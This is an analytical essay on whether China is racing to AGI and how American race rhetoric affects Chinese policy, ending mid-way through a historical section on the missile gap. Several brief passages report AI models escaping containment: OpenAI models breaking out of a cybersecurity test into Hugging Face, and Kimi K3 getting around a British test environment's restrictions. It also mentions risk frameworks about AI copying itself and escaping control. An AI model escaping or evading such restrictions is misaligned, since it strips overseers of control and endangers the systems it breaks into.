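A crash program should show up in how a country divides its money, equipment and people. A Chinese program that took 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year, would cost roughly $75 billion a year. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) proposes three other signs of a government racing to AGI: it would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, take over computing power from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and push developers to stop publishing their models. Chan found none of these signs in February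 2026.

| | In a crash program | In China up to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A large budget for AGI alone | Funding spread across chips, robots, new materials and other fields |
| Chips | As many imports as possible, gathered in a few huge clusters | Limits on H200 imports, and chips scattered among smaller clusters |
| Organization | One body in command of the best researchers | Rival companies and several institutes |
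| Publication | Secret models | Leading companies publishing their strongest models |

Much of the evidence on funding comes from a debate that ChinaTalk staged in April 2025 between two invented characters, a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer's strongest evidence is a five-year, 1 trillion yuan Bank of China program announced that January. That is about $28 billion a year, well short of $75 billion, and it covers the whole AI industry, including robotics and biomanufacturing. The Skeptic adds that state banks prefer safe, mature technologies. When China's industry ministry funded work on "AGI", the projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 chips each, and the same funding round also covered the metaverse.

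The scattering of China's chips is stronger evidence that it was not racing than the size of any budget, because even a poor country in a race would concentrate the chips it had. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. In theory that was enough for several clusters of 100,000, the scale American companies were building, yet nobody in China had built one. American export controls, which The Believer blames, surely reduced the supply, but they do not explain why the available chips ended up in small clusters, many of them underused.

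Chan's other signs are less conclusive. A government that expected a decisive contest within two or three years would want every foreign chip it could get, but one preparing for a longer contest might limit imports to protect its own chipmakers. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish models, and a state could run a closed project at the same time.

### What Beijing put in writing

The State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI mentions AGI once, in a line about mathematical models and theories. CSET's *China’s Advanced AI Research*, from 2022, gives much more weight to the plan's aim of a "first-mover advantage". It takes this to imply an ever-widening lead, because AI should eventually produce better versions of itself. The runaway lead is CSET's interpretation, and Beijing did not spend as if it were pursuing one. According to ChinaTalk, a much-publicized AI "megaproject"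 of the period spent only $300 million, on dozens of small research projects.

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI. This was the first time China's top leaders had used the term, but they did not go on to use it regularly. Xi Jinping led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025 without mentioning AGI, and the AI Plus plan that the State Council issued that August does not refer to it directly. The plan's headline targets are 70% adoption of AI by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Fortune (2025) reported that a planning official said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" among provinces, whereas a government in a hurry might well have tolerated some duplicated effort.

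Johnson (2025) makes the strongest case against this reading in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Johnson argues that Beijing has never chosen between spreading AI through the economy and pushing the frontier. Adoption brings in money and political support, and breakthroughs bring independence from foreign technology. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 to venture into AI's uncharted zones and in 2025 to "win the advantage". Johnson is right that a focus on applications does not rule out an interest in AGI.

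But Johnson often finds AGI in texts that do not mention it. Johnson writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and treats a 2025 ministry meeting on large models in factories as evidence that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. By that standard, almost any plan to use large models would count as a plan for AGI. Johnson also describes China's pursuit of AGI as a broad program of research, infrastructure and adoption, not a "quixotic moonshot". Most of that description is compatible with China having had no crash program.

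The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, gave both sides new evidence in March 2026. It tells officials to encourage several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The mention of AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, as the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if the 2017 plan's passing reference does not count.

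The Five-Year Plan uses the word "explore" in its phrase on AGI, but it makes AI Plus a top national priority, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. Johanna Costigan notes that the government's work report for 2026, which sets out plans for a single year, does not mention AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds the five-year plan's wording on AGI deliberately cautious, with no near-term timeline and no commitment to a single route.

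Paul Triolo reports in the DigiChina collection that the plan considers building "ultra-large" computing clusters, which an AGI program would need. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor, reads the computing sections as an attempt to get more use out of idle hardware. Local governments had built data centers to meet targets, often without checking whether anyone would use them.

### One term with two translations

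The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a machine with human-like abilities, or "general-purpose AI", which could describe a chatbot that also writes code. The same policy document can therefore look like a plan for AGI in one translation and ordinary industrial policy in another.

CSET's own staff disagree about what the Chinese term for AGI means. A translator's note in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025), an interview that CSET published in English, says that Chinese writers usually use the term for broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human thought. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who lead CSET's work on Chinese AGI, told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. They point out that Pei Wang,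 a colleague of the researcher who popularized "AGI", proposed the Chinese term for the same concept, and that Chinese writers often put "AGI" in parentheses after it.

Sceptics rely heavily on a *People's Daily* article that followed the 2023 Politburo meeting. ChinaTalk's Skeptic and Chan both cite it as proof that the leaders meant general-purpose AI, since it contrasts general AI with specialized AI that can do only one task. But in the passage Chan translates, the article also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can reason from one case to another in a human-like way, which is close to how many Americans define AGI. The article does not support a race, though. It says the technology is at an early stage, and neither Chan nor ChinaTalk reports anything in it about a runaway lead.

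The Chinese term for general AI has also become less ambiguous. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian points out that the new Five-Year Plan mentions general-purpose large models separately in the next sentence, so the term presumably means something else there. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will change everything. Even if the term is translated as AGI, the plan only calls for officials to explore it.

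### Provinces and research institutes

Local governments used the term more freely. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote general AI, including shared computing power, open training data and brain-inspired research. Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan and helped host a national competition with more than 300 teams. Shanghai listed five branches of AGI research in April 2025. Johnson treats these programs as trials for a national strategy, and Chinese policy often begins with local trials. But the applications the programs specify, such as health care, driving and city management, are fairly ordinary. Chan found that the documents use "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably.

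Some state-backed institutes, by contrast, exist to build AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. In July 2023 CSET published *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which tried to measure such work across the country. Its researchers listed a dozen topics they considered bottlenecks to AGI, including reasoning, memory and self-awareness. They searched Chinese and English databases for papers from 2018 to 2022, had an expert assess the results, and searched again using the names and institutions from those results. This produced 850 papers with more than 2,000 authors. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine.

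The study supports that conclusion about scientists but provides little evidence about national priorities. The researchers excluded thousands of papers on routine applications, so the 850 papers don't measure what share of Chinese AI research aims at AGI. They did not compare China with other countries, and any country with a strong AI field would publish on perception or pattern recognition, both of which count toward the total. Only 61 papers discussed AGI itself without addressing a narrower problem. CSET acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert's choices. Large language models, the approach most American laboratories were relying on, were not a particular focus.

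CSET also credits five Beijing institutions with 70% of the papers. It apparently got this figure by adding the institutions' separate totals, which would count joint papers more than once.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a more concrete project in Wuhan, a city in central China. One state-backed group there is supplying AI services to industry, and another is building a "social simulator", which models how residents behave. The second group hopes that AI will become more general by learning from a realistic environment instead of static text. China's main science funding agency has included similar simulations in its research guide for AGI.

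Hannas and colleagues go further and assert that China and the United States are in a race to AGI and that China's national government shares the goal. In a supporting note, they cite DeepSeek's description of itself and CSET's 2023 study, which gives examples of institutions doing AGI research. Neither is evidence of what the government wants. A research guide that includes AGI shows that officials are willing to pay for exploration, as the American government does in many fields it has no plan to rush.

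The scale in Wuhan was also modest. The city's AI computing center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure uses the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it is about the computing power of 400 Nvidia H100 chips. Wuhan's centers together were due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s on the same assumption. They also served hospitals, factories and gene sequencing.

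Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute and is chief scientist of the simulator project, does not want China to join the American race. In the January 2025 interview, Zhu complained that talk of data, computing power and chips as insurmountable barriers was an American narrative that drew investment to the United States. Zhu wanted China to stop rushing after foreign ideas and find its own route, using less data. Zhu is ambitious for China, and the interview describes the country as capable of "seizing the initiative" in general AI, but a scientist with this view is unlikely to ask Beijing to copy an American crash program.

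### Companies that want AGI

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation, so the translation is not in doubt. The heads of two other developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, have described similar aims. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, made the clearest statement in September 2025. He called AGI a certainty and only a starting point for superintelligence that would improve itself, which is very close to the American idea of takeoff.

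In early 2025 Alibaba also committed 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That averages $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. The four largest American cloud companies announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan.

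Chan argues that Chinese companies are competing mainly by getting more performance out of each chip, giving models away to win users, and building AI into cars, phones and robots. Chan accepts that this is partly a response to shortages of chips and money, so it does not prove that the companies would avoid competing to build huge data centers if they had more of both.

Some Chinese researchers also see less reason to reach AGI first. At a conference on AGI in Beijing in early 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, argued that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better. A company that believes this can want AGI very much without trying to be the first to build it. Other Chinese industry leaders openly doubted that AGI was near, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the most powerful AI was still far from it.

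The laboratories' work may matter more than the terms they use for it. Qian reports that MiniMax, a developer with a commercial reputation, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai described a system that fed its own experience back into training and found more than 100 new model designs in two days. An American laboratory would probably call this an early form of recursive self-improvement. Neither developer used the term, so an analyst who searched only for mentions of AGI would miss both.

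### Could Beijing be hiding its aims?

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2025 that China would not "engage in excessive international competition". He compared AI to a car whose driver needs working brakes before stepping on the gas. The official account, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), presents this as a general approach to AI. But as ChinaTalk's Believer objects, a government that was racing and wanted to calm its rivals would say the same thing abroad. Chinese officials use harsher language at home, where the Five-Year Plan refers to "fierce international competition" and borrows military phrases about storming fortified positions.

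Domestic plans are more informative than speeches at Davos because the government uses them to direct provinces, banks and ministries. If Beijing wanted the whole bureaucracy to pursue AGI, it would have to say so in those plans, though it could still run a smaller secret program without mentioning it in any of them. Chan thinks a government trying to hide such a program would have discouraged its companies from talking about AGI. That makes sense if the government wanted to hide any interest in AGI, but open talk by companies could also be good cover. CSET warns that countries rarely publish their strategic research, so a search of public papers could miss a military project.

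Each side also has fewer independent analysts than its number of publications suggests. Chan wrote the February essay, the Brookings article and the congressional testimony, and drew on ChinaTalk for the *People's Daily* argument. In September 2025 The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* reported that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that there was no sign of Manhattan-type investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of its two authors, also argued that Americans had constructed the story of a race. On the other side, Hannas and Chang worked on both the 2023 study and the Wuhan report.

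### Who was racing, and when?

These grades rest on public evidence. "Racing" here means putting AGI ahead of other goals in order to reach it before a rival.

| Actor | November 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | Very probably not racing | Probably not racing, but exploring AGI and investing much more in AI |
| Local governments | Not racing to AGI, though several subsidized "general AI" | Same |
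| State-backed institutes | Some pursuing AGI, mostly by their own routes | Same, with larger trials |
| Companies | A few pursuing AGI, including DeepSeek | More of them, including Alibaba, with far less money than American rivals |

The grade for the central government is less certain for 2026 because AI had become a much higher priority, Beijing had put AGI into a national plan, and a hidden program would have had more time to grow. Both grades support the argument that declaring a race could start one. Jacob Helberg's 2024 claim that China was racing to AGI might have fairly described DeepSeek. But DeepSeek could not order Alibaba to hand over its chips, and the central government, which had that power, had not used it.

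## Has American talk of a race changed what China does?

Beijing took AGI more seriously in early 2026 than in late 2024. In between, American officials talked a great deal about a race, but Washington also tightened its chip controls, DeepSeek became famous, and AI got much better. Timing can rule out an American statement that came too late to cause a Chinese policy, but it can't show that an earlier statement did cause one.

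### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI is the best-known case of foreign influence on its AI policy. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game with great prestige in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, China's best player, and the State Council issued the plan that July. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians, much as Sputnik had on Americans.

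The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016 and a third in December. According to one, Chinese researchers were already publishing more papers on deep learning than Americans were. Chinese planners had time to read these reports, and their own plan covers many of the same subjects, including research funding, training, safety and technical standards. But almost any government's AI plan would cover those, so the overlap is weak evidence that the planners borrowed from the reports.

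Chinese AI policy also predates AlphaGo's victory and the White House reports. The State Council listed AI among the priorities of its Internet Plus policy in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee. The match and the reports probably made Beijing more ambitious and quicker to act, but the Obama administration had not declared a race. Its reports were about research, jobs and regulation, and the match showed what the technology could do.

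Bequelin argues in *Shooting the Suns* (2026) that China's history of modernizing through science, together with current American pressure, shapes how it approaches AI, and that talk of a "race" obscures this. Deng Xiaoping made science the driving force of China's modernization after 1978, and in 1984 the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a small pattern-recognition laboratory that helped lay the foundations of Chinese AI. This history explains very well why China would want to lead in AI, but AlphaGo better explains why the State Council wrote its plan in 2017 rather than 2014.

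### After the chip controls

The October 2022 controls on advanced chips had much clearer effects than American talk of a race. China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization that December, and later restricted metal exports and announced its $47.5 billion chip fund.

Even the fund is ambiguous evidence, because it was the third in a series. The first, in 2014, raised about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, raised about 204 billion, an increase of 47%. The same increase again would have made the third fund about 300 billion yuan, but it actually raised 344 billion. Two funds are too few to establish a trend, and the second already came after American sanctions on Chinese telecom companies. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole third fund to the 2022 controls.

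Some Chinese writers connect American pressure to what China does. In a June 2026 issue of the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that outside pressure often stimulates innovation. Yang admitted that China still depended on foreigners for high-end training chips and was better at following than at finding new paths, but thought that a foreign blockade combined with huge domestic demand could free China from the Western "brute force" approach of piling up computing power and electricity. On this account, American pressure turned China away from the kind of race that Americans had in mind.

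An author in a Party journal has good reason to present a necessity as a choice. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a growing argument among Chinese technologists and officials that large language models are not the most strategic path, and calls it self-serving. It leaves open whether China took a different route "by choice or by necessity." If it was by necessity, the preference might disappear as soon as China had enough chips.

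The Politburo first called for attention to general AI in April 2023, six months after the controls and five months after ChatGPT appeared. Either or both could have prompted it.

### After the commission's report and DeepSeek

Two weeks after the U.S.-China commission's report of November 2024, Washington tightened the chip controls again. Beijing responded to the controls the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A response to the commission's recommendation would have been slower and harder to identify, since the recommendation had not yet harmed China.

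Cause and effect are even harder to separate in the events of January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, and American companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, the next day. Within days the Bank of China announced a five-year, 1 trillion yuan program for the AI industry. The program was probably not a response to Stargate, as some people took it to be, because a state bank does not usually design such a program in a few days. Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder and other entrepreneurs in February. Success at home had given Beijing a reason to spend more on AI regardless of American talk of a race.

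Chinese writers did notice Stargate. In a long survey of world AI published in September, Zhou Li (2026) cites it as an attempt to consolidate the American advantage, and also mentions a proposal that leading AI companies hand about 5% of their equity to a vehicle chosen by the government. Both examples involve money and ownership rather than slogans, and Zhou treats them as signs that Washington is giving up its hands-off policy. Zhou describes China's answer as cheap models that anyone can download.

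Chinese talk of superintelligence has also drawn attention in the United States. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive spoke in front of a screen reading "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reports that this helped drive the company's stock to historic levels, and that some Americans who had thought China cared mainly about applications took notice. An American who declared a race after that might have been reacting to a Chinese declaration, although it came from a company.

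### What Chinese writers were saying before the renaming

Superintelligence was already a familiar subject in the Chinese press when President Trump renamed AI in September 2026. On January 9, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran a dialogue on why the world was paying attention to it. The interviewer complained that some developed countries had the accelerator "to the floor". Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, replied that AI must not become an arms race. He thought a country might build the first superintelligence without international cooperation but could not make it safe for everyone that way, and that it would be better to go a little slower.

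The editor's note to the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), mentions an open letter, supported by AI pioneers, that called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. So at least some of China's interest in superintelligence came from scientists' warnings about it, and a rival government that follows the American debate over AGI will encounter those warnings as well as the hawks' arguments.

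Chinese writing on AI also used the language of competition before Trump's speech. In May Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a government research institute, wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, that developing AI quickly was a strategic question for China. An April survey by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, described China as a "first tier" AI power at a critical moment. Similar phrases from October could easily be mistaken for a reaction to the speech.

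Academics disagreed about whether superintelligence was worth discussing. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University was the lead author of a July report on risk in the "age of superintelligence". In an article earlier that year, Yang acknowledged that some scholars thought superintelligence was just new rhetoric, or a kind of entertainment promoted by the industry, but argued that dwelling on this would lead the discussion astray.

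### Extinction as "fearmongering"

In early September three researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. The Chinese press reported the warning within two days. In *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, Cowhig (2026) translates a report from the nationalist tabloid *Global Times* that repeats the warning and adds that the researchers did not consider a high-level threat imminent.

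Official reactions were cooler. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering". On September 13 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention extinction. His main fear was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, and his second was cyberattacks. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) counts six main risks in the essay, including a threat to the political regime.

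Chen also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security in every area, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. This is close to a security dilemma. But Chen was worried about what the models could do, and would presumably have worried even if Americans had built them without mentioning China.

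A Chinese official could believe that advanced AI might escape control and still reject American calls to slow down, suspecting that a slowdown would preserve America's lead.

Chinese regulators had been writing about loss of control for two years. In September 2024, two months before the commission's report, a safety framework produced under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the list of risks, and a commentary on the regulator's website referred to risks to human survival.

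### AI becomes "super intelligence"

President Trump described AI as a race in his speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). He claimed a large lead over China and rejected global control of the technology. He also said that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake.

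A week later Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to adopt the new term and to define it within 60 days, by November 28. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), one purpose of the order was to bring scattered state regulations under federal oversight, which has little to do with China.

The change makes American documents harder to interpret. If "super intelligence" can mean any AI system, a budget for it could pay for software that sorts tax forms. Americans have struggled to tell whether a Chinese phrase meant AGI or general-purpose AI, and Chinese analysts now have a similar problem with an English one.

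On September 26, after a summit between Trump and Xi, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded politely to Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence". The spokesperson said that China took the American view seriously and "respects the U.S. formulation", and that all sides could discuss the technology and look for consensus because it was still developing. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) and CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) both report this reply. Neither article quotes a Chinese response to the claim that whoever wins super intelligence wins.

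The circumstances make it hard to tell whether this apparent indifference is real. A foreign ministry that had just hosted or attended a friendly summit would respond politely to almost any wording, and a government that was alarmed and had decided to speed up would have no reason to announce it there.

Scholars were sometimes harsher. Jiang Yuhao, writing in a Chinese policy journal, argued that AI had not delivered broad productivity gains, could not learn the unwritten skills that factories depend on, and served a few monopolies that wanted to replace workers. Most of this argument is about economics and doesn't depend on Trump's renaming, although ChinaTechNews presents it as an attack on the new name. Jiang proposed open models, public computing infrastructure, and tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Someone with these views would see no point in a race to superintelligence,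 regardless of which country declared it.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

In mid-November a much more alarming article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the English phrase in 1965 for the result of recursive self-improvement. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is looser, and some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst".

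jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collects reactions to the article. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It did not call for slowing down.

Trump's speech is unlikely to have prompted the *Qiushi* article, though the article came eight weeks later. Trump had promised to encourage the technology, while the article warned about it. The regulators' 2025 framework, which mentions a sudden leap in intelligence, is a much more likely source.

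In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On July 24 *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary in which Zhong Yan (2026) asked who should take the blame if AI got out of control. Zhong cited warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, included the view of the sceptic Yann LeCun, and concluded that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong also blamed the American preference for markets over safety. In *People's Daily*, Meng Fanzhe (2026) drew a lesson from the accident that was more convenient for China, arguing that the world needed open Chinese models. Hugging Face had used one to investigate the break-in after American models proved less useful.

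Neither author needed a foreign argument to take the danger seriously. Zeng Yi had said at a forum in Beijing three weeks earlier that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction had always existed, according to the news site Guancha (观察者网). In his July 17 speech in Shanghai, Xi had asked for AI to remain under human control, though Xinhua's commentary on the speech (2026) gives at least as much space to growth and to helping poorer countries.

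If *Qiushi* had announced a new line, other official writers should have started repeating it. On December 1 *People's Daily* published an article on AI safety by Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences. Zhang lists systems getting out of control alongside hallucinations, misuse of data and deepfakes, but never mentions an intelligence explosion, and quotes Xi's July speech instead. Two weeks is not long, and one provincial scholar is a small sample, but so far this fits the view that *Qiushi* was not announcing a change of policy.

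### Laboratories that want AI to improve itself

Chinese laboratories had meanwhile become more open about recursive self-improvement. MiniMax had not used the term in February when it described its AI-written code, but by November, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs gives the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Roughly speaking, they expect machines to do people's work but don't expect the superintelligence that Americans think would follow.

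The idea was not new in China, though the companies might have picked it up from American laboratories, whose papers and announcements they follow closely. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, by logogram, describes a Chinese paper from about 2015 whose author expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. The author's reasons included that machines can cooperate on any scale and recursively improve themselves, and the author was hopeful about the result.

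Engineers could also arrive at the idea on their own. When a laboratory's models write most of its code, asking them to improve the next model is an obvious step. American and Chinese models have also shown similar dangerous behaviour, which American rhetoric does not explain. AsiaOne reports that in August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed a model's escape, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

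### Four explanations

American talk of a race could have provoked the Chinese government by making it fear what the US government intended. Chinese officials and companies could also have imitated American goals, ignored the talk, or responded independently to the same technical progress. Each of these could be true of different people.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
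| Provocation | Beijing answered chip controls with export bans, and Chen named American models as threats | No crash program had appeared by early 2026 |
| Imitation | Alibaba's roadmap and the laboratories' talk of self-improvement resemble American plans | National policy still stresses adoption, and the idea of self-improvement was in China by about 2015 |
| Indifference | The reply to the renaming was bland, and Jiang dismissed the American approach | Chinese officials and newspapers follow American AI closely |
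| Independent response | Beijing acted after AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and Chinese writers reacted to OpenAI's accident | Some Chinese measures came a day after American ones |

There is good evidence that American actions have provoked a response from China, but little evidence that American words have. In 2026 Chinese writers cited American models, spending, accidents and scientists' warnings far more readily than American declarations. But they may have avoided citing declarations on purpose, since an official who justified Chinese policy by pointing to a speech in New York would make Beijing look as if it were following the United States.

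The hardest possibility to rule out is that China is responding independently, because a technical advance can cause both the American declaration and the Chinese policy. Suppose a much better model appears in January. An American politician declares a race in February, which takes only a speech. Chinese ministries notice the same model, circulate drafts for a few months, and announce a new program in June. The program follows the declaration by four months but would have come without it. More examples of programs following declarations would not show that one caused the other if American politicians can always give a speech before Chinese ministries can plan a program.

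The renaming is more useful than most declarations for judging whether American talk affects what China does, because it changed the words without changing what any model could do. But it came in the same month as the extinction warnings and a summit, so its effect is hard to isolate, and Beijing has had only ten weeks to respond.

Better evidence may come from internal speeches. *Qiushi* often prints Xi's speeches months or years after he gives them. If Xi told officials in a late 2026 speech to spend more on AGI because Washington was determined to win, that would be strong evidence that American talk of a race had provoked China. It would not be conclusive, since leaders also use foreign threats to justify things they already want.

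Budgets are harder to fake. China's legislature approves the central budget each March, so the 2027 budget will be the first to reflect the renaming through the normal process. A shift of money from adoption to a few very large computing clusters would suggest that Beijing had changed its mind about AGI. Comparing AI with fields in which Americans had declared no race could help explain why. Quantum computing is a second test, because the commission presumed in late 2025 that China was racing there too. If declarations matter, Chinese spending on quantum computing should have grown faster after that than Chinese spending on similar fields without a declaration.

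The order in which Chinese ministries react could also help show whether China is responding to American technology or to American talk of a race. Scientists and the science ministry would probably notice a technical advance first, while diplomats and the security services would be the first to worry about a declaration. Chen's essay came from the security side, which is slight evidence that the talk provoked it. But his ministry also deals with cyberattacks, and the American models he named were unusually good at them, so he may have been reacting to the models themselves.

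## What do earlier arms races show about declaring a race?

The record of China's response since 2024 is short, and China's internal papers are closed. Some older rivalries ended long enough ago that historians can compare what one side said with what the other was doing. None matches the AGI case exactly, but each tests part of the argument.

### The German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb effort's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. Compton assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and might have started earlier. His warning also supported the faster American program he wanted.

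That same month, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against a crash program. Armaments chief Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. Although both sides knew about the same physics, German planners also thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

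No American had publicly declared a race to build the atomic bomb, so the Manhattan Project is not evidence that declaring a race provokes a rival. It does show that a government can race for years against a rival that has dropped out. It also suggests that secrecy had some value, because a public American announcement would have undermined the German belief that nobody could build a bomb in time, though Germany might still have lacked the resources to respond.

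By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb program was making no real progress. They could easily account for Werner Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Groves replied in January 1944 that while contrary possibilities remained, the Americans "cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Michael Kuiken reasoned similarly in 2024 when he told fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them. This reasoning is hard to refute because failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists.

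The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed Allied troops across Europe, found much better evidence. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, studied captured documents in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no atomic weapon and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later remark that this discovery came eight months before the first American test. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

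Alsos removed the original reason for the project, but work at Los Alamos went on much as before. By the end of 1944 the scientists there seem to have realized that Germany would not be the target, but only one of them left, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, and he may also have had other reasons. The Americans had set out to deter a German bomb and were now preparing to use their own against Japan, which had none. Wellerstein describes this as a gradual shift that began before Strasbourg, since Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, had discussed using the bomb against Japan with the president in June 1943.

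Stalin ordered a crash program after Hiroshima, but he was responding to a working bomb, which is much stronger evidence than a speech declaring a race.

### The missile gap

The missile gap did involve public declarations, and the boldest came from the Soviet Union, which was behind. It tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

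American agencies had little to check these boasts against, and their estimates varied enormously.

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 in 1960 |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 in 1960 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Air Force | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10–25 launchers at the time |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

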